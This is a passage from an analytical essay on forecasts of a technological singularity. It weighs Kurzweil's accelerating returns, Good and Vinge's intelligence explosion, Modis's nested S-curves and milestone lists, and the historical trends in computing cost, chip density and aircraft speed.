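Sandberg criticises the assumption that spending grows at a steady rate regardless of knowledge. If better technology made the economy richer, people could spend more on computing, which would improve technology further. If spending were proportional to knowledge, knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to its own square. Kurzweil's surge would then become hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time.

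In Moravec's equations, weaker feedback delays the singularity but does not prevent it. If spending is proportional to W^ε, where W is knowledge and ε is any positive number, and knowledge initially doubles every two years, the singularity comes after about 2.9/ε years, or 29 years if ε = 0.1.

Sandberg writes that any positive feedback would have essentially this effect. That claim is slightly too strong, because if spending rose only with the logarithm of knowledge, the result would be a double exponential like Moravec's.

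Kurzweil had noticed the problem himself. In the 2002 dialogue, he let both computing power per dollar and spending grow in proportion to knowledge, W, so that total computing power was W². Adding a constant human contribution of 1 gives dW/dt = W² + 1. The solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. He concluded that the choice between a wall and a surge depends on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions", and supposed that the formulas stop working just before infinity.

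In another exchange, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil argued for a weaker feedback. He thought the internet's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, n, rather than in proportion to n, so its total value grows like n ln n. If knowledge X grows at a rate proportional to X ln X, it again follows a double exponential.

He tentatively ruled out growth faster than a double exponential because infinite information seemed so unlikely. But a model that ends in infinity can still be accurate for decades, as von Foerster's curve was, so growth could be faster than a double exponential for a time.

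### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article in *Technology Review*. They pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is a claim that past rates of progress will continue, not a law of physics, and that such laws can stop holding. They also argued that faster hardware would not be enough to produce a singularity by 2045. It would also require software as capable as the human mind, which they thought would require a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works.

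Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to go further, so each advance makes the next one harder. In Kurzweil's account, better tools shorten the intervals between steps, but the complexity brake lengthens them, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Allen and Greaves did not rule out a singularity, but they expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near.

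Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He agreed that each individual technology eventually reaches its limits, but said the growth of computing had continued through several of them. He compared his law to thermodynamics, in which the behaviour of a whole gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule.

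The comparison with a gas is weaker than it looks, because even a small volume of gas contains trillions of molecules, whose irregularities average out. Computing has had thousands of small inventions, which may explain why progress within one technology is smooth. But the chain depends on changes from one technology to another, and computing has had only a handful of those.

Kurzweil's example for software was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about one minute, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is one favourable example, but it refutes the idea that software always improves slowly.

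Kurzweil answered the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design is simpler than it appears. The compressed human genome contains about 50 million bytes of information, far too little to specify every connection in the brain. (In his 2002 dialogue with Max More, he put the figure at 23 million.) He concluded that the design must consist largely of repeated patterns, which scientists can learn to describe. The genome's size does limit how much design information it holds, but not how much work it takes to find out how growing cells turn that information into a brain.

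AI has since advanced considerably without the detailed understanding of the brain that both sides thought it would need. This weakens Allen and Greaves's example more than their general argument. Researchers avoided one very complex problem, but later problems might still get harder faster than the tools improve.

### Machines that design better machines

Other writers argue for a singularity without relying on Kurzweil's trends. The table lists the nine meanings of "singularity" that Sandberg distinguishes, with the people he associates with them. The last column adds what each meaning seems to require of the growth curve.

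| Meaning of "singularity" | Associated with | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart | Growth that is exponential or faster for long enough |
| Self-improving technology | Gary Flake | Better tools that speed up the next improvement |
| Intelligence explosion | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Minds that can improve on their own design |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | A ceiling above human intelligence |
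| Prediction horizon | Vernor Vinge | Change that present-day people can't foresee |
| Phase transition | Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen | A new form of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West | Growth that makes society unstable |
| Inflexion point | Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis | A ceiling |
| Infinite progress | Few, if any | Infinity at a finite date |

Only infinite progress is incompatible with a ceiling, and the inflexion point can't exist without one.

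In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion. Good argued that a machine far surpassing any human at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

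Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added that each generation of machines might take less time to develop than the one before. He argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine the results before trying things out in the world. If machines ran such simulations much faster than humans do, they would bring a similar jump in speed.

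This argument doesn't depend on extending a curve. Vinge used the trend in hardware to estimate a date, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. A slower trend would have changed only the date. Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, insisted on separating the singularity from such curves in *Re: What is the singularity?*, a message to a mailing list. He used the term to mean the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting failure of predictions, and thought people had confused it with graphs that go to infinity, such as the hyperbola for world population.

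However, the argument shows only that a better machine could follow, not how much better it would be. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50% more capable than itself, and the next improvements are 25%, 12.5% and so on. Every machine in this endless series is better than its designer, but capability levels off at about 2.4 times that of the first machine. Even this might transform human life, so a low ceiling doesn't necessarily refute Good, but it does rule out the more extreme versions of his intelligence explosion.

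The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, a guide for believers in the singularity, describes an extreme version in which an AI keeps doubling the speed of its own processor, each time in half the time. This is the same idea as Solomonoff's, and any minimum time for design or manufacture would keep the speed from reaching infinity.

Vinge took the possibility of a ceiling seriously. In 1993 he wrote that if engineers never automated the design of complex hardware, the growth of computing power would start to level off in the early 2000s. This would look like a golden age, but also be the end of progress. While Kurzweil expected pressure and investment to produce the next technology, Vinge thought that human designers alone would eventually fail to keep up.

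Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, suggested that software's effectiveness might rise only with the logarithm of hardware's. If hardware doubled every year, software would then improve by the same fixed amount every year. Large software projects would fail, demand for faster hardware would weaken, and software would become too poor to support radical new hardware research. Vinge still considered a singularity the most likely future if no catastrophe occurred, but stressed that it is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

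### Escaping resource limits by shrinking

John Smart, a futurist who studies accelerating change, answers the objection that growth runs out of resources by arguing that the most advanced systems need less and less space, time, energy and matter for each computation. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he suggests that advanced civilisations would therefore build ever smaller and denser computers instead of spreading through space. These computers would eventually approach the density of a black hole.

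This is a good reply to the comparison with rabbits. A rabbit always needs about the same amount of grass, so a fixed supply of grass limits the number of rabbits. If the energy needed for one calculation halves every two years, the number of calculations a fixed supply of energy can power doubles every two years.

Miniaturisation can raise the ceiling enormously, but Smart's argument replaces a limit on resources with a limit on size, and exponential shrinking reaches any such limit fairly quickly. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the key dimensions of technology were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade. The smallest features on chips were then about 130 nanometres wide. At that rate they would shrink to the size of an atom in a little under 40 years and a proton in about 110. Smart accepts that there is an end point, which is why his forecast finishes with something like a black hole.

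### A singularity at the midpoint

The Extropians were a transhumanist group that formed around *Extropy*, a magazine More helped found in 1988. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Krieger, Forste and colleagues make a ceiling part of the definition of the singularity. They start with the same feedback between population and invention as Kremer's model, and they expect the acceleration to end as technology approaches fundamental limits such as the speed of light. Progress must then be fastest at one particular time, which they call the singularity because it happens only once.

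Sandberg models this idea with a logistic curve, which puts the singularity, the point of fastest progress, at half the ceiling. The FAQ never mentions a logistic curve, and its argument works for any S-curve, including the Gompertz curve, where progress is fastest before the halfway point.

Krieger and colleagues give 2035 as the most common guess for the near edge of the singularity, and support it with a calculation from 1998. They put the raw capacity of a brain at 10^17 bits per second. For the cost of hiring one engineer, a company could buy about 100 personal computers, with a combined capacity about 1/50,000 of the brain's. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, the gap closes in about 32 years, or around 2030. This estimates when computers will match brains, not when progress will be fastest, at the midpoint of the S-curve. Estimating the midpoint would require a figure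 for the ceiling, which the calculation doesn't include.

The date also depends heavily on what one plots. Suppose technology can improve a trillionfold in total, or about 40 doublings. If the level of technology follows a logistic curve, absolute progress is fastest after 39 doublings, with only one left. If the logarithm of the level follows that curve instead, percentage growth is fastest after 20 doublings, when technology has reached only a millionth of its ceiling.

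## Modis's argument that the whole chain is itself an S-curve

The Extropians expected technology as a whole to follow an S-curve, with the fastest progress still to come. Modis also expects it to follow a larger S-curve, but he thinks we are at the steepest point now, so change should soon start to slow. He bases this partly on how small S-curves fit inside large ones, and partly on a list of major turning points in history.

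### Small S-curves inside a large one

Modis (1994), in *Fractal aspects of natural growth*, broke a logistic curve down into a series of smaller logistic curves. The small curves at the beginning add little and are soon over. Those in the middle add the most and last the longest, and after that they shrink again. In his 2012 chapter, Modis gives a table that relates the length of a small curve to the level reached on the large one. Here is part of it:

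| Length of small curve (longest = 1) | Level if lengths are growing | Level if lengths are shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 0.24 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 0.30 | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| 0.41 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.70 | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| 1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Modis cites two cases in which small S-curves added up to a large one. Price found that chemists discovered the stable elements over three centuries in four regularly spaced phases, and Marchetti found that Italy's railways spread in three waves.

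But both totals were limited for reasons unrelated to nesting. Only 80 elements have a stable form, and Italy has a finite amount of land for track. The limit on elements also depends on which ones are counted, because physicists later learned to make unstable elements, and 118 are now known.

Nested S-curves are possible, but the logistic equation doesn't require an outer one. It describes a single process with a fixed ceiling K and has no term for whatever comes next. Modis wrote in 2007 that logistic growth needs something that can multiply and a limited niche for it to fill. To show that a chain of technologies follows an S-curve, he would have to prove that its niche is limited.

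Modis's construction also doesn't provide a largest curve, which a ceiling on all growth would require. If small S-curves can form a large one, large ones can form a chain too. Modis accepts this in particular cases. He suggests that the world's population might level off near 10 billion and later start growing again, because Marchetti calculated that the Earth could support about a trillion people. If each large curve added ten times as much as the one before, total growth would have no ceiling, even though each group of small curves had one.

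One of Modis's own chains never levels off. In what he calls a "harmonious" succession, each new curve is 3% complete when the old one is about 90% complete, and the growth rate rises and falls like a sine wave. By the logistic formula, the midpoints are then about 5.7/r years apart, where r is the growth-rate constant of each curve. If all the curves are the same size, growth never falls below about 60% of its average speed, and the level keeps rising forever, fluctuating around a straight line.

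In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis concedes that a new S-curve may take over from an old one, but answers that growth is slow in between. Slow periods don't limit growth, however. The chain described earlier had them and still grew tenfold every ten years.

### What shorter intervals mean

In Modis's construction, the small curves get shorter only in the second half of the large one. He imagines a worker who loads computers onto trucks and notices the names on the boxes changing three times as often as they used to. From the table, the worker could conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil would conclude the opposite, because he thinks replacements come sooner when engineers have better tools.

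Whether growth has sped up or slowed down depends on the size of the gains. Suppose a company used to release a new computer every six years, each twice as fast as the last, so that speed grew by 12% a year. Now it releases one every two years. If each is still twice as fast as the last, speed grows by 41% a year. If each is only 10% faster, speed grows by 5% a year. Growth stays at 12% a year if each is 26% faster. The worker can't tell which of these is happening without testing the computers.

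Modis applied the table to Microsoft Windows, measuring the life of each version by the time until the next one. Windows XP had lasted the longest, so he put it at the middle of the large curve. Vista had lasted 57% as long as XP, and Windows 7 would last 53% as long if its successor came out in 2012, as it did. He concluded that Windows would be 68.6% to 80% exhausted by then and would stop growing by the late 2020s.

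Microsoft's later release dates allow a test. (The shares for Vista and Windows 7 differ slightly from his because these are the dates of general sale.)

| Version | On sale | Years until next version | Relative to XP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP | October 2001 | 5.3 | 1.00 |
| Vista | January 2007 | 2.7 | 0.52 |
| Windows 7 | October 2009 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| Windows 8 | October 2012 | 2.8 | 0.52 |
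| Windows 10 | July 2015 | 6.2 | 1.18 |

The lifetimes of Windows versions should have kept shrinking, but Windows 10 lasted longer than XP. Under Modis's rule, this moves the halfway point from XP to Windows 10 and the end from the late 2020s to around the middle of the century.

Modis could reply that Microsoft changed its habits, since it added new features to Windows 10 about twice a year. If each of those updates counts as a new version, the lifetimes fall to about a tenth of XP's, and Windows comes out as more than 97% exhausted. The estimate therefore moves from half exhausted to nearly exhausted depending on when Microsoft chooses a new name, and neither figure measures how much Windows improved.

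### From 302 events to 28 milestones

Modis's evidence for an S-curve that covers all of technology comes from a much larger study, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), for which he collected thirteen lists of major events since the Big Bang. The lists contained 302 events in total and included one by the astronomer Carl Sagan, one by the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and one by Modis himself.

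Modis sorted the events into periods that get longer further back in time, and found that they fell into 28 clusters. He treated each cluster as one milestone and dated it by its peak. The last five are the Renaissance; the industrial revolution; modern physics, with the car and radio; DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy; and the internet, which he dates to 1995.

To measure how much change each milestone brought, he began with a definition:

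importance = change × time until the next milestone

Since he had kept only the most important events, he treated all of them as equally important. The change is then simply

change = I/gap

where I is the same constant for every milestone and the gap is the time until the next one. If I = 1, a milestone followed by a gap of 50 years has a change of 0.02.

This is a big assumption, because nobody measured the change itself. The gap after the wheel and writing was about 2,470 years, and the gap after DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy was 45 years. According to the formula, the second group changed the world 55 times as much as the first. That figure follows from the dates alone, though some people might agree with it. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the nested construction, in which the small curves bring smaller gains as they get shorter, because the formula always treats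 a shorter gap as a bigger change.

Modis then plotted the change against the number of the milestone instead of its date, because recent milestones are too crowded to show on an ordinary time scale. He fitted two curves. One was an exponential, and the other was the bell-shaped curve that shows the speed of logistic growth. Each gives the change for future milestones, which the formula turns back into gaps. The logistic fit gives the internet a change of 0.0265, for example, so the next milestone should come 1/0.0265, or about 38 years, after 1995. These are the dates in his 2012 chapter:

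| Milestone after the internet | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential fit implied that by 2022 a new milestone would arrive every six days, and that change would become infinite less than a year later. Modis considered this absurd, which was one of his reasons for preferring the logistic fit.

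His other reason was that the logistic curve fitted better. He calculated that if the logistic curve were right, random errors would have a 70% chance of producing mismatches at least as large as those he found. If the exponential were right, the chance would be 30%. The test therefore rules out neither curve, and the two differ mainly at the most recent milestones, where the data are weakest. Only Modis's own list and Sagan's reached the twentieth century, and Modis had to assign the errors on the latest dates arbitrarily.

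A reviewer pointed Modis to a list of 13 events by Richard Coren, and he repeated the analysis with it. The fit was excellent, but change peaked around 1860 rather than 1990. Modis called this exceptionally good agreement for such a short list, though he admitted it had to be partly luck. The 130-year difference is negligible on a scale of 15 billion years, but it's a very large error for someone who wants to know whether change is slowing down now.

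Modis also saw seven smaller S-curves in the data, from the formation of the galaxy to the rise of science. He drew these by hand because the points were too few and too scattered for a fit. Since a series of S-curves can approximate any rising curve, these seven are weak evidence that smaller S-curves nest inside a larger one.

### Why the missed dates do not refute exponential growth

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* (2020), Modis pointed out that the exponential fit would have predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared, while the logistic fit's date of 2033 had not yet arrived. He took this as confirmation that there would be no singularity.

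The missed dates are evidence against the curve Modis fitted, but that curve is exponential only in the milestone number. Each change is about 2.1 times as large as the one before, so each gap is about 0.47 times as long. The gaps after 1995 are about 13.7 years, 6.5, 3.1, 1.5 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to only about 26 years. By the singularity theorem, this chain reaches infinity at a finite date, and its curve plotted against time is a hyperbola.

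If growth were instead exponential in time, the pace of milestones would rise by the same percentage every year. At the rate implied by the last two gaps, of 50 and 45 years, the next milestone would be due around 2036, three years later than the logistic date. The absence of milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 therefore fits this exponential as well as it fits Modis's S-curve. The missing milestones do rule out infinite change in the early 2020s, but Kurzweil never predicted that.

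### Kurzweil and Korotayev read the same list

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used Modis's milestones as evidence that change is accelerating. He plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, on logarithmic axes. The points fell close to a straight line, a pattern he called exponential.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that it is hyperbolic. He calculated the number of milestones per year, which is 1 divided by the gap, and found that it follows

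rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

almost perfectly, where t is the year. In 1829, 200 years before the singular date, the formula gives about one milestone per century. Two thousand years before it, the formula gives about one per millennium.

This is the earlier chain whose intervals shrink by a constant ratio s. The constant in the formula, 2.054, equals 1/(1 − s), so s is about 0.51 and each interval is about half as long as the last.

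Korotayev had serious doubts about how Modis chose, described and dated the milestones. A second list changed his mind. It was by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who worked independently and used different sources. Only one milestone has more or less the same name and date on both lists, yet Panov's list gave nearly the same formula, with a constant of 1.886 and a singular date of 2027.

People remember recent events better and list more of them, which may explain the striking match more simply than a law of history does. Modis raised this objection to his own argument in 2012, after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on his list. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, or whether anyone would remember either of them in a thousand years. He wrote that fading memory would be enough to explain the whole pattern.

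It would also explain why the two lists agree. Both men made their lists within a few years of each other, so the events on both lists get closer together towards about the same date, and the calculated singularity falls shortly after it. Someone making such a list in 1900 would probably have found a singularity in the early twentieth century.

The near-perfect fit isn't conclusive either. Even if each gap took up a random share of the time left before the singular date, anywhere from a tenth to nine tenths, the points would still lie close to a straight line on a chart that runs from decades to ten billion years. Modis also made even spacing on such a chart more likely by choosing periods that widen steadily into the past, so that each would contain one cluster.

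Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, answers that people are unlikely to forget milestones of the highest importance. He adds that the forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for much forgetting. This is a reasonable defence of the dates, but it means his claim about the peak of human history depends on about half a dozen events.

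Korotayev doesn't expect anything to become infinite in 2029. He reads that date as a sign that the pace of change is turning from acceleration to slowdown, and notes that the world's population has already stopped following its own hyperbola. His conclusion is close to Modis's, although he starts from a curve with no ceiling. He infers the slowdown from population rather than from the milestones.

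Modis doesn't think the slowdown has to be permanent, and his forecast would make a chain of large S-curves. In an interview with HSE University, he put the singularity in 2018 and predicted a new wave of acceleration from 2030, with another singularity in about 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years.

Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, also found that the pace of change in the universe fell after the Big Bang, in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, and that the acceleration occurred on Earth over the last four billion years. If so, Modis's original curve, which started at the Big Bang, combined a slowdown with a later acceleration.

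David LePoire has his own nested logistic model. In a 2013 passage that Korotayev quotes, he divides the past into three long phases: life, humans and technological civilisation. He expects three more, beginning with advanced biotechnology and closer links between people and computers, because half the discoveries are still to come at the midpoint of a logistic curve. This leaves room for much more change than the word "slowdown" suggests. But the number three assumes that the present is the midpoint and that the curve is symmetrical. On a Gompertz curve, which is asymmetrical, 63% of the growth is still to come when progress is fastest.

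### Whether AI counts as a milestone

Modis now thinks the milestone he expected in 2033 arrived ten years early. His 2025 paper counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023. For that paper, he dropped everything before the domestication of fire and reduced 128 events to 14 milestones. From the Renaissance on, the gaps between milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years.

The last gap is a problem for the 2002 forecast, whose curve peaked at a change of about 0.0266 and so implied a minimum gap of about 38 years. Modis regards the new results as largely compatible with the old ones, but his new fit for the major milestones has a peak about 40% higher and moves it from around 1990 to around 2015. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits to single S-curves also tend to put the midpoint close to the date of the forecast.

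None of the 13 gaps in the new list is longer than the one before it. The slowdown appears only in the future part of the fitted curve.

In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) gives a physical reason to expect complexity to peak and then decline. When someone pours cream into coffee, the cup is easy to describe at the start, when the cream is on top, and at the end, when everything is mixed. It is complicated only in between, while the cream swirls. Entropy, a measure of disorder, rises along an S-curve throughout. Modis argues that complexity roughly follows the speed of that rise, so it has to decline once the rise slows.

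But unlike a cup of coffee, the Earth constantly receives new energy from the sun. Even if complexity must eventually decline, the analogy doesn't show when. Modis admits that the relationship between entropy and complexity doesn't always hold, and he offers the idea as something to explore, not as proof.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the internet, but by 2025 he expected it to add slightly more. His formula can't yet be used to calculate AI's contribution, because the result depends on the gap before the next milestone. If that milestone comes around 2051, as he forecasts, AI and the internet will count about equally. If it comes in 2033, AI will count for nearly three times as much, even if nothing about AI is different.

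The choice of events also depends on judgement. Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, but most of the events came from four lists: Sagan's, Boyer's, one that Modis had made with a colleague, and one that ChatGPT generated and he edited. Four scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, reviewed the result and suggested one or two additions each. Sagan and Boyer made their lists decades before 2023, so AI's place on the list depends on the judgement of Modis and his advisers and on ChatGPT's output. The AI milestone now also includes social media, which Modis had doubted in 2012.

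Counting AI as a milestone seems reasonable, but its date is much less clear. Modis dates milestones by when society began to feel their effects. Dating AI to 2012 instead, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests, would shorten the gap from 28 years to 17 and make the peak much higher.

The new curve allows no gap shorter than about 27 years between milestones, so it predicts that another milestone as important as the internet will not arrive before about 2050. One in the 2030s would contradict the curve, but only if people had agreed beforehand on what would count.

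## What the history of computing, flight and other technologies shows

Modis's list is hard to test because people don't agree on how big milestones such as AI are. Calculations per dollar, aircraft speeds and the energies of particle accelerators are easier to check because engineers measured them at the time. In all three fields, new technologies replaced old ones for decades, but only calculations per dollar are still growing at anything like their old rate.

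### Computing since 1850

Kurzweil's 49 machines span the twentieth century. The economist William Nordhaus went back further in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which collected prices and speeds for 253 devices and compared them with clerks doing sums by hand in 1850. By 2006, a dollar bought about 7 trillion times as much calculation as it had in 1850.

Almost all of that came after a sharp break in the trend around 1944. The best machines before the Second World War were 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk, but they were expensive, and the downward trend in the cost of a calculation was too weak to distinguish from zero. The table converts Nordhaus's rates into doubling times for calculations per dollar. It also gives the doubling times from Kurzweil's fitted curve, taken at the middle of each period after 1945.

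| Period | Nordhaus's data (years) | Kurzweil's curve (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Over 100 | 4.1 in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Kurzweil's curve speeds up smoothly. In Nordhaus's data, progress is very slow until the first electronic computers, then fast, and then slower for three decades before it picks up again. Nordhaus couldn't explain the slowdown. It overlaps with the switch from separate transistors to microprocessors, so it might be the kind of slowdown that a chain of S-curves produces between one curve and the next. Much of the acceleration in Kurzweil's chart seems to come from drawing one curve through a slow period and a fast one.

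Nordhaus had to change how he measured computing performance as the machines changed. He used the speed of addition until about 1944, more complicated formulas after that, and tests with modern software for recent machines. These changes could have distorted the record, but the enormous rise is real, since his index grew at nearly the same rate as the speed of addition alone from 1900 to 1978.

The intervals between replacement technologies did not keep getting shorter, though. In Nordhaus's data, electromechanical machines start in 1902, relays in 1939, vacuum tubes in 1942, transistors in 1956 and microprocessors in 1971. The intervals are 37, 3, 14 and 15 years, and there has been no replacement in the 55 years since. Kurzweil expected flat chips to run out of room by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but the processors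 beside them are still silicon chips covered in transistors.

Computing kept improving anyway, because engineers kept finding ways to improve the chip. In Kurzweil's theory, growth continues because a new technology replaces one that is reaching its limits. The history of the chip fits that theory only if we count each major improvement as a technology of its own.

### Six pulses inside one technology

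Someone who does count that way can find a chain inside the microchip. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, took the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel offered in each year from 1959 to 2013 and calculated its transistors per square millimetre. They divided by area because chips also got bigger, which allowed manufacturers to add transistors without shrinking them. They found six logistic pulses:

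| Midpoint of pulse | Years from 10% to 90% | Ceiling (transistors per mm²) | Multiple of previous ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 | 18 | – |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 350 | 19 |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 | 8 |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 | 11 |
| 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 | 22 |
| 2008 | 9.5 | 8.9 million | 13 |

(The paper prints a last ceiling a thousand times higher, but the error range beside it matches the figure here, so this looks like a misprint.)

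A typical pulse raised density more than tenfold in about six years, and then density hardly changed for at least three. The intervals between midpoints are 6, 8, 11, 8 and 9 years, with no sign of shrinking, and the multiples show no upward or downward trend. With an average multiple (q) of about 14 and an average interval (T) of 8.4 years, the formula g = ln q/T gives an envelope that doubles every 2.2 years. The chain fits the textbook case of exponential growth, which lasted here for half a century.

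The evidence for six pulses is mixed. Burg and Ausubel's six-pulse model beat both a two-pulse model and a pair of exponentials on a score that penalises extra parameters. But it has 18 parameters, fitted to at most 55 yearly data points. They also searched specifically for bursts followed by pauses, and a pause may mean only that Intel had no denser product to sell that year.

Two pulses, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, also fit the same data reasonably well. The interval between steps is either about 8 years or 29 years, depending on the model. The pulses describe how density rose, but we can't use them to count inventions.

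Burg and Ausubel then fitted a larger logistic curve to the six midpoints, which they call speculative, and projected that density would level off after one or two more pulses. Density has since risen at least another tenfold. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022, made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre. That is 11 times the last ceiling in the table. The projection allows for this rise, but it would be wrong if density went far above 1.7 billion transistors per square millimetre, which is about where two more pulses of average size would take it.

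### Calculations per dollar up to 2025

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers the years after Nordhaus's data end, using 470 graphics chips (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. GPUs do many calculations at once, which makes them useful for AI. Their speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years.

A newer series from the same research group, Epoch AI, covers AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (with a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3 years). It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Anyone who had looked only at the first 18 months might have thought the trend was over.

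The two series don't measure quite the same thing. The older one counts calculations with 32-bit numbers, a standard format that keeps about seven decimal digits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that this allows a consistent comparison, but that many newer chips are faster with less precise numbers. The newer series multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a chip that doubles its speed only by halving its precision scores the same. Circuits that specialise in the arithmetic AI needs do raise the score.

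By either measure, doubling takes longer than the one year Kurzweil reported in 2001. His curve implies a doubling time of 0.9 years in 2025 and about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000. By Epoch's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a level his curve had passed by 2017. This comparison favors Kurzweil because it includes only the cost of the chips, not the rest of the computer.

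So growth in computing is still exponential, but the acceleration he saw in the twentieth century hasn't continued. An 8-year delay matters little if the question is only whether computers will become vastly more powerful, but it matters more for his claim that each doubling comes sooner than the last.

### Fifty years without a faster jet

The official airspeed record covers aircraft that take off under their own power. These are some of the marks certified by the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale:

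| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Propeller | 41 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Propeller | 429 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

Propeller aircraft raised the airspeed record 18-fold in 33 years. Jets raised it another 4.7-fold over the next 37 years, and it hasn't been broken since. In kilometres per hour, jets added almost four times as much as propellers, so someone looking only at absolute gains in 1976 would have seen no sign that the record was about to stop rising.

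Propeller and jet engines both ran into physical limits. As a propeller plane speeds up, the tips of its blades approach the speed of sound and waste more and more power. At three times the speed of sound, compression heats the air entering a jet engine to hundreds of degrees, so the engine can burn less fuel before its turbine blades fail. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the final record to ramjets, which use the aircraft's own speed to compress the air, but the SR-71's engines were turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at top speed.

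Engineers built machines faster than the SR-71. The American X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. In 2004 NASA's small uncrewed X-43A flew at nearly ten times the speed of sound with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic. Neither led to an aircraft that could take off from a runway and beat the SR-71. That plane's main job was taking photographs, which satellites could do without risking a pilot. The post concludes that the economic and regulatory will for anything faster was missing, which seems right. Jets had reached a physical limit, but the chain of S-curves seems to have ended there for lack of demand.

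The chain of S-curves in airliner speed was even shorter. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s. In *thechnology*, a 1997 exchange on the Extropians' mailing list, one participant blamed the stall on the oil embargo and the ban on supersonic flight over land, and insisted that the technology could have stayed on its curve. Another replied that exponential growth often ends at barriers nobody expected, and asked who in 1970 would have predicted that noise and oil politics could stop American aerospace. He added that governments had tried to force the growth to continue and got Concorde, which lost money.

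The second writer has the better argument about what growth curves can predict, because a curve is just as flat when growth stops for lack of buyers as when it reaches a physical limit. The distinction still matters in the longer term, because buyers can return.

### The forecast of infinite speed by 1982

Before the speed record stopped rising, forecasters used the envelope of vehicle speeds to make one of the most successful technology forecasts of its time, and then one of the worst. The rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine described both. *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (Stine, 1961) reports that the US Air Force's research office plotted top speeds in 1953, from walkers and horses to trains and planes. Each vehicle's speed levelled off, but the overall curve kept getting steeper. The officers used it to predict that something would reach orbital speed late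 in 1957 and escape the Earth's gravity soon afterwards.

Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe escaped the Earth in January 1959. If Stine's account is accurate, the officers' curve was a remarkable success, but he told the story after the fact and gives no details of how they drew it.

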